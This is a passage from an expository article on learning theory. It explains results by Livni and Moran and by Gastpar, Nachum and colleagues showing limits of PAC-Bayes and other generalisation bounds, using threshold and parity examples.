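Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, construct a case where PAC-Bayes bounds fail on a much simpler task. Inputs are points on a line, and the label depends on which side of an unknown threshold a point lies. The learner can choose any threshold that fits the training data. With 74 examples, its error is at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of the points.

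The KL divergence can be large if the analyst must choose the prior without knowing the distribution of the data. Among a billion separate short intervals on the line, at least one has a prior probability of no more than one in a billion. If half the data lie at each end of that interval, an accurate predictor must put nearly all of its posterior probability inside it, so the KL divergence is at least about ln(10⁹), or 21 nats. With enough intervals, the divergence can be made arbitrarily large.

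A prior that depends on the data distribution could avoid this problem by putting more weight on the right interval, but Livni and Moran prove that even such a prior is not always enough. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which, whatever the prior, the algorithm either learns badly or has a large KL divergence from the prior with substantial probability. To prove this, they find a set of positions on which the algorithm's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the examples. Its predictions then change at places specific to each sample, and no single prior can put enough weight on all of them.

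This theorem applies to PAC-Bayes bounds that follow SGD's trajectory, since the KL divergence of a whole trajectory is at least that of its final weights. But the distribution in the theorem depends on the algorithm and requires an enormous number of possible positions. If the threshold is a 32-bit number, a uniform prior limits the KL divergence to 22 nats, and the bound allows a generalisation gap of only 0.016 at n = 60,000. The theorem also doesn't cover priors trained on part of the data. The learner can choose its threshold using half the examples and keep Q equal to P, which makes the KL divergence zero in the bound on the other half.

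### The same network and data with different errors

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a bound of any form, including one without a KL divergence, can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every algorithm and every data distribution. They call a setting overparameterised if the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn all the distributions under consideration.

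Their first result applies to bounds that depend only on the training set and the final network. An algorithm can use such a bound to choose, from all networks that fit the training labels, the one with the lowest bound. In an overparameterised setting, this algorithm must have a high error on some distribution, so its bound there must also be high. A network that labels every input correctly also fits the training data, so its bound is at least as high. An algorithm that always outputs this network has zero true error, so the bound is far too loose for it.

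Numerically, the result is that if a class of networks has VC dimension V and n is at most V/2, every estimate of the true error is wrong by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. For example, suppose there are V equally likely images and n = V/2, so about 61% of the images are not in the training set. The network could label all of these correctly, or only as accurately as random guessing, which would make its error about 0.30. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

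Gastpar and colleagues include PAC-Bayes flatness measures applied to large networks in this category, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The first result does not cover a bound that uses SGD's trajectory, because the trajectory contains more than the final network.

Their second result does cover it, because the bound can use a complete description of the algorithm. For SGD with a known random seed, this description and the training set determine every iterate. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain parts of a rich class of problems well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all distributions in the class.

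Their example uses parities, which label a string of bits by whether a fixed subset of them contains an odd number of ones. With 100 bits and 60 examples, at least 2⁴⁰ parities fit the training labels. Suppose SGD on a suitable architecture learns the true parity whenever it belongs to a particular group. If a parity in the group and one outside it both fit the training set, SGD follows the same trajectory and returns the same network whichever of them is true. The network's error is close to zero if the true parity is the one in the group and about 1/2 if it is the other, because two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. An estimate of the error calculated from the training set and the trajectory is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least about 1/4 in one of them. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the figure is 0.45.

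This result rules out a bound that is tight for every distribution, but not one that is tight for SGD on ordinary images. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, for which tight bounds remain possible. The result also does not apply to estimates from a validation set, which use examples held out from training. They regard such estimates as measurements that give little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

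The parity example also limits how well the bound can rank networks trained on different datasets, since two networks with errors of 0 and 1/2 would receive the same bound. It does not limit the ranking of learning rates or widths on a single dataset, where the distribution stays the same and the trajectories differ.
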